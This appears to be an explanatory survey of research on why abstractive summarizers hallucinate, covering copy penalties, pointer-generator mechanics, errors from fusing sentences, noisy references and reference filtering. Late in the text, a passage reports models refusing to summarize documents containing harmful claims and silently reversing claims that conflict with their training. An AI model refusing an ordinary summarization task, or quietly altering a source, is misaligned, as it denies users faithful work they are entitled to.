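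In the court example, suppose the summary so far is "the supreme court reserved its", and the model gives "verdict" a probability of 0.5 and "decision" 0.35. "Verdict" would be the sixth word of a copied fragment. With h = 4, the factor for a sixth word is 0.62, which lowers the probability of "verdict" to 0.31. "Decision" is not in the source and keeps its 0.35, so it now ranks first.

To get more copying instead of less, the decoder divides by the penalty, which turns it into a reward.

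Dreyer and colleagues evaluated 10,200 summaries, 600 from each of 17 combinations of model and setting. They used four models, one trained on CNN/DM, one on XSum and two on Multi-News. Annotators judged one randomly chosen sentence from each summary, shown beside the nine most similar sentences from the source. This shortcut seems to have worked reasonably well. On seven sets of 150 summaries, the annotators' faithfulness rates had a correlation of 0.88 with those of professional news editors, who read the summaries and articles in full.

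| Decoding setting | CNN/DM model: MINT | CNN/DM model: faithfulness | XSum model: MINT | XSum model: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, h = 1 | not tested | not tested | 55.8% | 53.7% |
| Reward, h = 2 | 9.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 51.7% |
| No change | 17.6% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Penalty, h = 4 | 43.5% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| Penalty, h = 2 | 70.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

Faithfulness falls at every step toward more abstractive output for the CNN/DM, XSum and Multi-News models. Between the least and most abstractive output, it falls by about three points for every ten-point increase in MINT for the CNN/DM model, and by about four for the XSum model.

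The two models differ much more in their overall faithfulness. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results to estimate its faithfulness at a MINT score of 50%, which was 84.4% for the CNN/DM model and 56.7% for the XSum model. The XSum estimate involves some extrapolation, because that model's MINT score was still 55.8% with the strongest reward for copying. But the measured results also show a large gap. The CNN/DM model with the harshest penalty for copying was more abstractive than the XSum model with the strongest reward (70.8% against 55.8%), yet it was 23 points more faithful.

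These figures also give a rough idea of how much of the difference in faithfulness between the datasets is associated with abstractiveness. Without any penalty or reward, the CNN/DM model is 46 points more faithful than the XSum model. At equal abstractiveness it is still 28 points more faithful, so about 60% of the gap remains, most likely because of what each model learned from its references. Similarly, the Multi-News model trained on more heavily shortened articles was less faithful than the other Multi-News model at the same MINT score.

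For a given model, more abstractive output predicts lower faithfulness. But you can tell little about how faithful a summarizer is from its MINT score alone, because differences in training data or model can affect faithfulness more than a large change in copying does. Bottom-Up and BART had nearly equal MINT scores on CNN/DM but differed by 24 points in faithfulness, while the CNN/DM model lost only 18 points over its entire range of abstractiveness.

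### Does forcing a model to rephrase exaggerate the drop?

A penalty on copying makes a model use words it would otherwise rank lower, and this may cause some of the errors. The penalty also treats all copied words alike, whereas people who rephrase a text usually keep its names and numbers. A good paraphrase of the court report could replace "verdict" but would have to keep "supreme court", and with h = 2 that two-word phrase alone halves the summary's probability.

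The CNN/DM version of See and colleagues' network is especially likely to copy proper nouns and amounts of money. Wilber and colleagues limited copying by setting a minimum probability of generating each word instead of copying it. With a minimum of 0.25 or 0.5, the summary of the Raheem Sterling article hardly changed, apart from a repeated sentence. With a minimum of 1, an extreme case in which the network could not copy at all, the summary got Sterling's age and number of goals wrong and included a match between Manchester United and Manchester City that is not in the article.

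This evidence comes from a handful of summaries by an older network, which had no pretraining and had learned few paraphrases beyond simple substitutions. BART does better when pushed mildly toward abstraction. Dreyer and colleagues asked people to compare the CNN/DM model's ordinary summaries with those it wrote under the h = 4 penalty. More people found the penalized summaries more informative (46.5% against 36.5%), and slightly more found them more coherent. ROUGE scores barely changed, and the penalized summaries, with a MINT score of about 44%, were still closer to the articles than the human-written references, which average 59.6%.

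Most of the loss in faithfulness came with the harsher penalty, which made the CNN/DM model's summaries much more abstractive than the references. Going from no penalty to h = 4 raised MINT by 26 points and lowered faithfulness by four. Going from h = 4 to h = 2 raised MINT by another 27 points but lowered faithfulness by ten. Highly abstractive summaries may be harder to get right, but the penalty also interferes most at this setting. The four-point loss is therefore probably the better estimate of how much faithfulness this model loses through ordinary rephrasing.

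Interference cannot be the whole explanation, though. A reward for copying also moves a model away from its usual wording. The XSum model normally writes very abstractive summaries, and the strongest reward lowered its MINT score by 25 points. Its faithfulness rose by eight points, when it should have fallen if any departure from the model's usual wording caused errors.

The relation also appears without any change to decoding. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, saved BART and PEGASUS at ten stages of fine-tuning and had each saved version summarize 800 articles. The models copied heavily at first and less as training went on. On CNN/DM and on a dataset of radio interviews, the share of sentences with errors rose as copying fell. When BART was fine-tuned on CNN/DM, copying dropped suddenly about 30% of the way through training, and errors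 rose suddenly at the same time.

On XSum, BART was about as abstractive as the references after only 10% of its training. Its rate of faithfulness errors kept rising with further training, although its summaries did not become more abstractive.

This study used an automatic faithfulness detector rather than human annotators to count errors. Dreyer and colleagues found that DAE, a detector from the same research group, correlated only 0.35 with human judgements on CNN/DM summaries, so the details of these curves are uncertain.

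Two other studies trained models to copy to different degrees and found no loss of faithfulness in the more abstractive ones. *HydraSum* (Goyal, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) used a version of BART with two decoders, one trained mainly on the references that copied least and the other on those that copied most. On CNN articles, 48% of the two-word sequences in the abstractive decoder's summaries appeared in the article, compared with 82% for the extractive decoder. Human raters judged 93% of the abstractive summaries and 89% of the extractive ones faithful.

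This result is weak evidence against a trade-off. The raters saw summaries of only 50 articles per dataset, so a four-point difference could easily be chance. They were also lenient, accepting 85% of an ordinary BART model's XSum summaries, while Dreyer and colleagues' annotators accepted 45%. Raters who miss most errors are unlikely to notice which decoder makes more of them.

In the other study, Song and colleagues trained one model to predict only headline words that occur in the source, and another to predict new words as well. On Gigaword, about 99% of the first model's words came from the source, compared with 81% of the second's. People rated how well the headlines preserved the original meaning from 1 to 5. The first model scored 2.79 and the second, more abstractive model scored 2.87. All six sets of headlines, including the human-written ones, scored between 2.6 and 2.9, so the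 ratings did not separate them well.

Near-total copying brought no benefit, which does fit the results for the quartile models, whose faithfulness had almost stopped improving once their coverage reached 87%. Restricting a model to the source's words can also force it into errors. For example, given a sentence in which experts predict that German economic growth will "grind to a halt next year", the copying model wrote "german experts to grind to halt next year".

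## How errors enter when a model rephrases and when it copies

A summarizer writes one word at a time, so a hallucination begins when an unsupported word gets a higher probability than a supported one. The reason is hard to trace in most models, but it is easier in See and colleagues' pointer-generator network, which calculates the probabilities for copying and generating words separately before combining them.

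### Following one word through the decoder

Before each new word, the decoder gives every word of the article an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. It uses them to form a weighted average of the encoder's representations of the source words. From this average and its own state, which reflects the summary so far, it calculates a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary of 50,000. It also calculates p_gen, a number between 0 and 1. This is the switch that Wilber and colleagues held above a minimum to force the network to generate. The probability of a word w is then

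P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × Σ aᵢ

where P_vocab(w) is the word's probability in the vocabulary, aᵢ is the attention weight on the source word at position i, and the sum runs over every position where w occurs in the article. For a word that is not in the article, the second term is zero. For a name that is not in the vocabulary, the first term is zero, so the network can write it only by copying.

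For example, a model summarizing the article in which Raheem Sterling "has managed just six goals" might have written "Sterling has scored just" so far. The following numbers are invented. Half of the model's attention is on "six", and its vocabulary distribution assigns a probability of 0.10 to "six" and 0.30 to "three", which is not in the article.

| p_gen | Probability of "six" | Probability of "three" |
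|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.432 | 0.17 × 0.30 = 0.051 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.200 | 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 |

"Three" becomes more probable than the correct word once p_gen passes about 0.71, even though the attention is still on the correct word. This happens only because "three" is a more common continuation and so has a higher probability in the vocabulary distribution.

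A low p_gen doesn't prevent errors if the attention is in the wrong place. If half of the attention had been on some other number in the article, the network would have copied that number instead. In *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019) attribute the factual errors of pointer-generator networks to attention that moves wrongly between parts of an article.

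The 0.17 in the table is the real average of p_gen when See and colleagues' network summarized new CNN/DM articles. During training, the average rose from about 0.30 to 0.53. The researchers think the network copies more after training because it no longer has a reference summary to follow. p_gen is highest at the start of a sentence, where two copied fragments join, and where a period cuts a copied sentence short. The network therefore copies most of its words but relies more on its own predictions to connect them.

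See and colleagues also tested a version that could not copy, which often replaced an uncommon word with a more common one. In one article, Nigeria's newly elected president, Muhammadu Buhari, is confident his administration can "thwart criminals and others contributing to nigeria's instability". The version without copying wrote that the administration would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy", while the network with copying kept "thwart criminals".

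### How transformers copy

BART and most later summarizers are transformers, which usually have no p_gen or separate term for copying. They generate pieces of words, so they can spell out an unfamiliar name, and they copy by giving a high probability to whatever comes next in the source. *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products* (Marfurt and Henderson, 2022) shows that while BART copies a passage, its decoder's attention advances through the article one word at a time. This appears as a diagonal line on a chart of summary words against source words, and the line is clearest in the tenth and eleventh of the decoder's twelve layers.

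When a model has no explicit copy switch, researchers have to infer whether a word came from the article. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) removed the article and checked whether BART still predicted the same next word, using both the original pretrained model and a version fine-tuned for summarization. On XSum, about 70% of the word choices depended on the article. For another 17.6%, both versions made nearly the same prediction without it.

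Many words in this second group are prepositions and determiners, which grammar largely fixes, but some convey facts. In a summary of an article about the London mayoral election, BART gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 after "Labour's Sadiq" without access to the article. The surname was correct, but BART would probably have predicted it for a different Labour politician called Sadiq too.

A summary word that also appears in the article may not have come from it. One CNN/DM summary mentions a woman who wanted "to emulate Kylie Jenner", as the article does, but pretrained BART gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 without the article as input. Xu and Durrett suspected that BART's pretraining data included some of these stories, and they found about 4.5% of the CNN/DM test examples in a public web dataset similar to those used for pretraining. Measures of word overlap count such words as copied,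 so they can overstate how much a model relied on its source.

### Familiar continuations

These learned associations cause errors when an article says something unusual. The "Nigel Goldsmith" error in the summary of the article about the London mayoral nomination may be an example. The article mentions the party UKIP, whose leader at the time was Nigel Farage, and the full summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

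In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues tested this kind of error systematically by replacing each person's name in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies with one from another country, leaving the stated nationality unchanged. In one example, they renamed the French sprinter Antoine Richard "Naoki Tsukahara". The paragraph still described "a former athlete from France" who had won French titles, but a BART model fine-tuned on XSum wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

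BART gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the stated one in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names and under 4% with American or African names. PEGASUS, also fine-tuned on XSum, did so in only 4.6% of summaries with Asian names. It also copied much more, with a density of 8.5 compared with BART's 2.0.

Copying may not be the only reason PEGASUS did better, because it also had weaker associations between names and countries. When Ladhak and colleagues had the pretrained models complete "[Name] is a citizen of", BART gave the right country for 71% of the Asian names and PEGASUS for 44%. The countries that each model hallucinated most often in summaries were generally those whose names it identified best.

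A model can also make fewer of these errors without copying more. When the researchers fine-tuned only a small number of BART's parameters, the overall error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7%, while density fell slightly, from 2.05 to 1.72. *AdvSumm* (2025) also reports that its training method for reducing bias produced far fewer wrong nationalities for Asian names than BART did, though the rate rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

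Once a model has started an unsupported detail, it may complete the detail with confidence. Marfurt and Henderson measured BART's uncertainty at each word of a summary that contained an extrinsic hallucination. Uncertainty was high at the first hallucinated word and low at the hallucinated words that followed, since each new word only had to fit the words before it.

### Combining facts from different sentences

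Intrinsic hallucinations are a particular risk in sentence fusion, where a model merges two or more source sentences into one. For *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues collected 500 fused sentences from five systems trained on CNN/DM and 100 from the reference summaries. About four crowd workers compared each sentence with its article. They judged 61.7% of the systems' sentences and 88.4% of the reference sentences faithful.

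The result depended heavily on how a sentence combined its sources.

| Method of fusion | Judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Joins passages of similar length from two sentences | 82.6% |
| Joins a longer passage to a shorter one | 69.4% |
| Replaces a pronoun or description with a description from the other sentence | 53.1% |
| Any other method | 25.2% |

The last figure probably exaggerates the danger of ambitious rewriting. A word-matching program chose the two article sentences that each summary sentence supposedly merged, but the workers found that these covered only 27% of the content of the summary sentences in this group. Some of those summary sentences may therefore be inventions or material from elsewhere in the article rather than fusions.

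See and colleagues' network was the most faithful of the five systems, at 76.9%, though this figure is rough because it is based on only 37 sentences. Bottom-Up, which builds on that network, reached 56.9%. See and colleagues' network also fused sentences less often, in 6% of its output, compared with 16% for Bottom-Up and 32% for the reference summaries. Lebanoff and colleagues suggest that Bottom-Up identifies words worth including but not which of them belong together.

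Joining pieces of the source text can also introduce errors. In the article about Buhari, he plans to fight corruption, which has long plagued Nigeria, and to curb violence in the northeast. One version of See and colleagues' network wrote that he would "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". Almost every word comes from the article, but the sentence attaches the location of the violence to the fight against corruption. The researchers nevertheless call the summary accurate, though repetitive.

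Pretrained models make similar mistakes. Xu and Durrett describe an article about the dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin, whose horse Valegro will retire after the Olympics in Brazil. BART combined information from two sentences and wrote that Dujardin was retiring. In an example from Marfurt and Henderson, BART wrote that Mike Tyson "lived in a gaudy, abandoned mansion in Ohio", applying a description of the house today to the time when he lived there.

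Such errors are hard to find by looking at a model's attention. Marfurt and Henderson expected the encoder to show only weak connections between passages that the summary had wrongly combined. That was true of the Tyson sentence, but adding this measure made their hallucination detector less accurate overall. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, tried to identify unfaithful summaries from how concentrated the decoder's attention was. Their accuracy averaged 57.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The same approach worked well for detecting machine translations that were almost unrelated to their source. The researchers conclude that a summarizer can attend to the right words and still misrepresent them, though their measure was also crude, because it averaged over many parts of the model.

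### Error types in four systems

Maynez and colleagues compared how often four systems made intrinsic and extrinsic errors. They sampled 500 XSum articles and collected five summaries of each, one from the journalist and one from each system. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each summary and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

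The systems were PTGEN (See and colleagues' pointer-generator), TConvS2S (the XSum system called TConv above) and two transformers with the same basic design, TranS2S and BERTS2S. TranS2S began training with random parameters, while BERTS2S began with parameters from the pretrained model BERT.

| Share of summaries | PTGEN | TConvS2S | TranS2S | BERTS2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an intrinsic hallucination | 19.9% | 17.7% | 19.1% | 16.9% |
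| With an extrinsic hallucination | 63.3% | 71.5% | 68.1% | 64.1% |
| With either type | 75.3% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| Faithful | 24.7% | 21.5% | 20.7% | 26.9% |
| Faithful or factual | 27.3% | 26.9% | 25.3% | 34.7% |

PTGEN, the only system with a copy mechanism, had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations and the most intrinsic ones. Maynez and colleagues explain that it copies words well but lacks the inference needed to combine them correctly. This fits the Buhari example, but only half of the pattern has statistical support. PTGEN had significantly fewer extrinsic hallucinations than TConvS2S, but the four systems did not differ significantly in intrinsic hallucinations, and the gap between PTGEN and BERTS2S was only about 15 summaries out of 500. All four had significantly more intrinsic hallucinations than the journalists' summaries, 7.4% of which contained them.

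This comparison also does not show what happens when a model copies heavily. Durmus and colleagues found very few copied three-word runs in the pointer-generator's XSum output, so the model was not extractive despite its copy mechanism.

BERTS2S produced the most faithful summaries, even though it has no copy mechanism. It had fewer hallucinations of both types than TranS2S, so pretraining seems to have helped it both to avoid additions and to combine facts correctly. Its additions were also more often right, with 7.8% of its summaries unfaithful but true, compared with 2.6% for PTGEN. The associations that lead a model to give Tsukahara the wrong nationality can also supply a correct fact that the article leaves out.

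### When copied sentences mislead

A summary made entirely of sentences copied from the source can still mislead, because readers interpret a sentence partly through its neighbours, and an extractive summary gives it new ones. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often this causes problems. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 CNN/DM articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Two annotators independently checked each summary for five kinds of problem, then discussed their differences. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

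| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A pronoun or similar expression has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A connecting word or sentence fragment creates a false link | 1.1% |
| A connecting word or sentence fragment lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

One of the articles says that most people who try to climb Mount Everest do not reach the top, "But they do leave their trash." It continues, "That's why an experienced climbing group from the Indian army plans" to collect waste from the mountain. One system left out the sentence about trash, so "That's why" referred to the climbers' failure to reach the summit. Another system, which extracts parts of sentences, placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers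 had died trying to reach the peak.

The 30.3% includes summaries that are confusing but state nothing false, such as one that begins "But they do leave their trash." Only wrong references and false links meet the usual definition of unfaithfulness, and these affected at most 5% of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 30% of abstractive CNN/DM summaries are unfaithful. By that standard, extraction is much safer, though not free of errors.

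The "misleading" category is also the most subjective. At least one annotator applied it to 149 summaries, but the table counts only the 79 to which both applied it. In one case, the selected sentences could make a reader think that a group of football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

Taking the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest problems, because they usually follow on from one another. Systems that picked sentences or fragments for their word overlap with the reference summary caused the most, because these often came from the middle of the article and depended on earlier text.

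A summary can also keep a claim but drop its conditions. Buhari says in the article that he is confident of thwarting criminals "by cooperating with neighboring nations". Both versions of See and colleagues' copying network reported his confidence but left out the cooperation it depended on.

The experiments that found copying safer could not detect many of these problems. Durmus and colleagues left out copied sentences, and Dreyer and colleagues' annotators did not judge how a summary's sentences fitted together. Automatic detectors have a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues found that FactCC and DAE scores correlated at only 0.11 and 0.05 with the number of problem types people had marked in a summary. The experiments that favored copying may therefore slightly overstate its advantage.

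### Source text and stored knowledge

Large language models learn far more about the world in training than BART did, so what they learned can conflict with a source more often. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this conflict in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model in effect scores both the answer it learned in training and the answer in the supplied text, then outputs the one with the higher score. The second score depends partly on how the text is arranged, so reordering the passages can change the answer.

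Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested how this affects summaries using 940 pairs of documents. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Both documents in a pair used the same template, but one claim agreed with what models have learned, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other contradicted it. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, and may separately note that it disagrees.

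All 22 models and training checkpoints were less faithful to documents that conflicted with their expectations, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was close to zero for contested political, moral and scientific questions, where the researchers expected models to have no firm answer. This suggests that a model overrides the text only when it has a strong expectation.

The gap includes refusals as well as false summaries, however, because both count as unfaithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on documents with harmful or prejudiced claims it refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim without comment only 1.3% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed 46.9% of such claims without comment. These reversals are intrinsic hallucinations by the definitions used here.

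That version of Tulu 3 had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its overall gap was 4.2 points before this stage and 31.2 after it. To look for the cause, Zahraei and colleagues trained a smaller model. After preference training, removing safety-related examples made this model 7.5 points more faithful to documents with harmful claims, but only reduced the overall gap from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Safety training explains only part of the problem. In the factual and mathematical documents, the model seems to have replaced the source's claim with what it had learned.

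Conflicts with ordinary text may produce milder changes. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, the models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts, but they almost never reversed a claim. Most often they softened it, for example by writing that a post "claims" something it had stated as fact. Many readers would accept that as a fair summary, so these rates depend on a strict standard.

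Asking models to reproduce a document's conclusion almost word for word reduced the conflict for most of the openly available ones, whose gaps were generally smaller than in the other tasks. Claude Sonnet's gap, however, grew to 45.4 points, the largest in the study.

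## What reference summaries teach a model

A fine-tuned summarizer learns from its reference summaries both what to include and how to word it. When many references contain facts that are missing from their articles, the model learns to include facts that aren't in the article it is summarizing.

### Why training rewards unsupported facts

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, give an example from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the first sentences of news articles with their headlines. The source sentence reports that Microsoft "is finally unveiling a new system for operating personal computers". According to the headline, the upgrade becomes available to businesses on Thursday, but the sentence doesn't mention a day.

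Suppose that 30% of the headlines for sentences like this one name a day that the sentence leaves out (an invented figure). If the model gives headlines with a day a total probability of q, this choice adds an average of

−0.3 × log q − 0.7 × log(1 − q)

to its training loss. The average is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.3. A more cautious model with q at 0.001 would lose almost nothing on the headlines without a day but 6.9 on each of the others, for an average of 2.07. Training therefore pushes the model to expect a day about as often as the references contain one. Since the sentence gives no clue to which day it was, the model can only guess.

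If a model assigns a 30% probability to adding a certain kind of detail, a decoder that always picks the most likely wording may never add it. But if most reference summaries add that kind of detail, adding it becomes the most likely choice.

Kang and Hashimoto trace the problem to this loss having no upper limit. A model that gives zero probability to a single reference has an infinite loss, so it must allow for every reference, including bad ones. They illustrate this by fitting a bell curve to numbers that mostly lie near zero, with a smaller group far to the right. The curve with the lowest loss stretches over both groups and peaks between them, where there are few numbers.

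In a sample of 300 Gigaword headlines classified by hand, 35% required facts that were not in the source. The average loss was 34.3 on these headlines and 20.5 on the rest, so about a third of the headlines produced nearly half of the total loss. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by getting better at predicting unsupported facts.

### How much the references add

Hallucination in reference summaries is best documented for XSum. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the journalists' summaries, which serve as the references, as well as the output of four systems. They found hallucinations in 76.9% of the references. Most were extrinsic, and 73.1% of the references contained at least one extrinsic hallucination. The four systems hallucinated about as often as the journalists.

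Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, since the journalists knew the story, but over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The models had learned from the reference summaries to add background, but not the knowledge they needed to do it correctly.

Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, found that 59.9% of the locations named in XSum's references do not appear in the article. For some other types of entity, the share is as high as 79%. One article describes a fire at a company called Plasgran in Wimblington. The reference correctly places the fire at a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, although the article gives neither the county nor the type of business. A model trained on such references had learned to name a county, but it named the wrong one, placing the fire at a recycling centre in Oxfordshire.

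References in other datasets also add entities. According to *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), about 30% of CNN/DM references contain an entity missing from the article. This is compatible with the earlier finding that people marked only 1.6% of the words in these references as unsupported, because one added name is a small part of a 56-word summary.

*mFACE* (2022) checked the reference summaries in XLSum, a dataset covering 45 languages, using an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The model classified fewer than half of the references as supported by their source texts in every language except English, Japanese and Nepali. The exact shares are uncertain because such models may be less reliable in languages with little training data.

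### The same references with less source text

Comparing models trained on different datasets does not isolate the effect of unsupported content in the references. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned PRIMERA, a model for long documents, on three scientific datasets. Its summaries of hospital stays, a task with very noisy references, received an automatic faithfulness score of 53.3, while its abstracts of chemistry and biomedical papers scored 86.0 and 86.9. But the hospital references were also about twice as long as the reference abstracts, and the source documents were longer.

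Dreyer and colleagues came closer to a controlled test with Multi-News, in which a professional editor's summary covers several articles. They trained one BART model on articles cut to a combined 800 words and another on the same articles cut to 500, with the same reference summaries. Any reference detail found only in the extra 300 words was therefore supported in the first training set but not in the second.

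| Decoding setting | 800 words: MINT | 800 words: faithfulness | 500 words: MINT | 500 words: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying, h = 2 | 26.8% | 82.2% | 33.6% | 73.5% |
| No change | 37.0% | 73.5% | 45.9% | 66.5% |
| Penalty for copying, h = 4 | 56.1% | 68.5% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| Penalty for copying, h = 2 | 76.2% | 53.5% | 79.7% | 46.5% |

With ordinary decoding, faithfulness was 73.5% for the 800-word model and 66.5% for the 500-word model. The gap was 7 to 9 points at every setting, and each figure is based on 600 summaries, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the 500-word model learned to hallucinate more because its reference summaries still drew on text missing from its input.

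The 500-word model was also more abstractive, which could explain part of the gap. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results. At equal abstractiveness (a MINT score of 50%), faithfulness on these lines is 68.9% and 64.4%, so about two-thirds of the seven-point difference remains.

Even the other third may have little to do with paraphrasing. The shorter articles overlap less with the unchanged references, so the 500-word model probably became more abstractive by learning to write words that were not in its input.

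An important weakness of the test is that each model summarized articles cut to the length it was trained on, so the 500-word model had less information when it wrote the summaries that people judged. Testing both models on the same text would have shown how much of the gap came from training.

### Added facts, new wording and missing details

A reference summary may add facts, reword the article, or leave out details such as names and numbers. People often call all three abstractive, though a model can learn something different from each.

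When reference summaries add facts that are not in the article, a model learns which facts tend to go with which topics. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a PEGASUS summary that mentions Ivan Watson, although the article does not. Watson is a CNN correspondent who appears in other stories about Yemen in the training set, so the model probably learned to associate him with the country.

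References that accurately reword the article teach a model to paraphrase, and the model adjusts to them quickly. In their study of training dynamics, Goyal and colleagues took a BART model that had learned to write abstractive XSum summaries and trained it further on CNN/DM. At first its summaries were highly abstractive, but after a few training steps it copied about as much as a model that had never been trained on XSum.

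Models trained on CNN/DM copy more from the source articles than the reference summaries do. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the models learn best from the easiest examples, which are the references with the most copied wording. Further training raises the probability of the less extractive references, but copied wording remains more probable, so the decoder keeps producing it.

References that leave out names and numbers should teach a model to leave them out too. If the model had written only that a fire broke out at an industrial site, it would have avoided the mistake about Oxfordshire. Some models may therefore look more faithful because their summaries are vaguer and give a reader less to check.

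The effect could be large when people judge whole summaries. Suppose a model gets each claim right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. A summary with five claims would be entirely correct 59% of the time, and one with two claims 81% of the time, even though the model is equally accurate on each claim. Scoring each claim separately would remove the advantage of making fewer claims, but it could still favor vague claims if they are easier to get right.

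The evidence for this hypothesis is thin and mostly indirect. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022), a study of customer review summaries, notes that generic statements such as "the service was helpful" are likely to be faithful, and it measures how generic each system's summaries are. But it assumes this link rather than testing it, and reviews differ from news, where names and figures are often the point of the story.

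A vague summary could also do well under one set of scoring rules and receive no clear verdict under another. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an automatic evaluator to label a sentence with no factual content as faithful, with low confidence. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) treats a statement as ambiguous if it is so vague that it would fit many different situations.

A direct test would be to train the same model on the same references with and without their names and numbers, then count the errors and the correct details in its summaries.

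### Copying comes early and hallucination late

A model learns some features of its reference summaries faster than others. BART and PEGASUS copy heavily at first. On XSum, BART's errors kept increasing long after its summaries had become as abstractive as the references.

Goyal and colleagues looked for the reason by examining the probabilities BART gave to individual reference words. One XSum article describes a suspect package at the offices of the politician Naomi Long. BART learned early on to predict "package", which is in the article, with high confidence. It learned only later to predict "Party", which the example's annotators count as hallucinated. Throughout training, BART generally gave hallucinated reference words lower probabilities than supported ones.

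This makes sense if the article helps the model predict supported words, while unsupported words depend on patterns it must learn from many other examples. Stopping early could therefore prevent some hallucinations, but it would also lower ROUGE, the usual measure of quality. BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 to 44.7 over the last 90% of training.

Fine-tuning may also undo earlier training for faithfulness. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) trains a model to be faithful before fine-tuning, but warns that ordinary fine-tuning can make the model lose that faithfulness completely as it learns to imitate the hallucinations in the new dataset. The method therefore edits hallucinations out of the references.

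### Filtering references

The simplest remedy is to remove bad references. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) filtered out references that named entities not found in the source. According to *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), this filter kept 99% of the training examples in CNN/DM, 92% in Newsroom and 66% in XSum.

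The share of XSum references that passed the entity filter is surprisingly high, given that Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in 76.9% of the references they checked. If that rate also holds for the training set, only about 23% of its references are fully supported, and nearly two-thirds of those that passed the filter still contain something the article does not support. An entity filter cannot detect an added event or a wrong verb, and it may accept a full name when the article gives only a surname.

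Even so, removing unsupported names seems to help. *Entity-based SpanCopy* compared models on original and filtered versions of several datasets. Entity consistency was always better on the filtered versions, with the largest gains on XSum and on arXiv, a collection of scientific papers. The study also tested a mechanism that helps PEGASUS copy whole entities from the source. It improved entity consistency by only 0.66 points on the original XSum but by 7.98 points on the filtered version. Making names easier to copy probably helps little while the references still contain names that are not in the source.

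Later work does not show a consistent benefit. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) compared dropping the whole example with dropping only the reference sentences that contain unsupported entities. On CNN articles, dropping sentences reduced the hallucination rate by 26.8%. On XSum, where each reference is a single sentence, dropping the whole example worked better but reduced the rate by only 3.3%.

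*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) filters references by more than their entities. It combines several measures to score each reference for consistency with its article, and keeps the references that score higher. *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation* (2024) reports that this kind of filtering works better than filtering by entities alone.

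The filter is also much stricter with CNN/DM. It keeps 53.5% of the training examples there, compared with 58.0% for XSum, even though CNN/DM has far fewer unsupported words. The share of examples a filter keeps is therefore a poor guide to how clean the dataset was.

Filtering a small dataset may leave too few examples to teach a model to write well, even if all the remaining references are faithful. The entailment filter in *mFACE* keeps 557 of the 1,313 Scottish Gaelic examples.

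Removing unsupported content from reference summaries can also teach a model to write less. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) used an entailment model to delete unsupported sentences from training summaries of charts. Hallucinations dropped significantly, though 4 of 50 generated summaries still contained extrinsic ones. But 28% of the summaries from the model trained on the filtered data were a single sentence long, because the filter deleted sentences without replacing them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making fewer claims.

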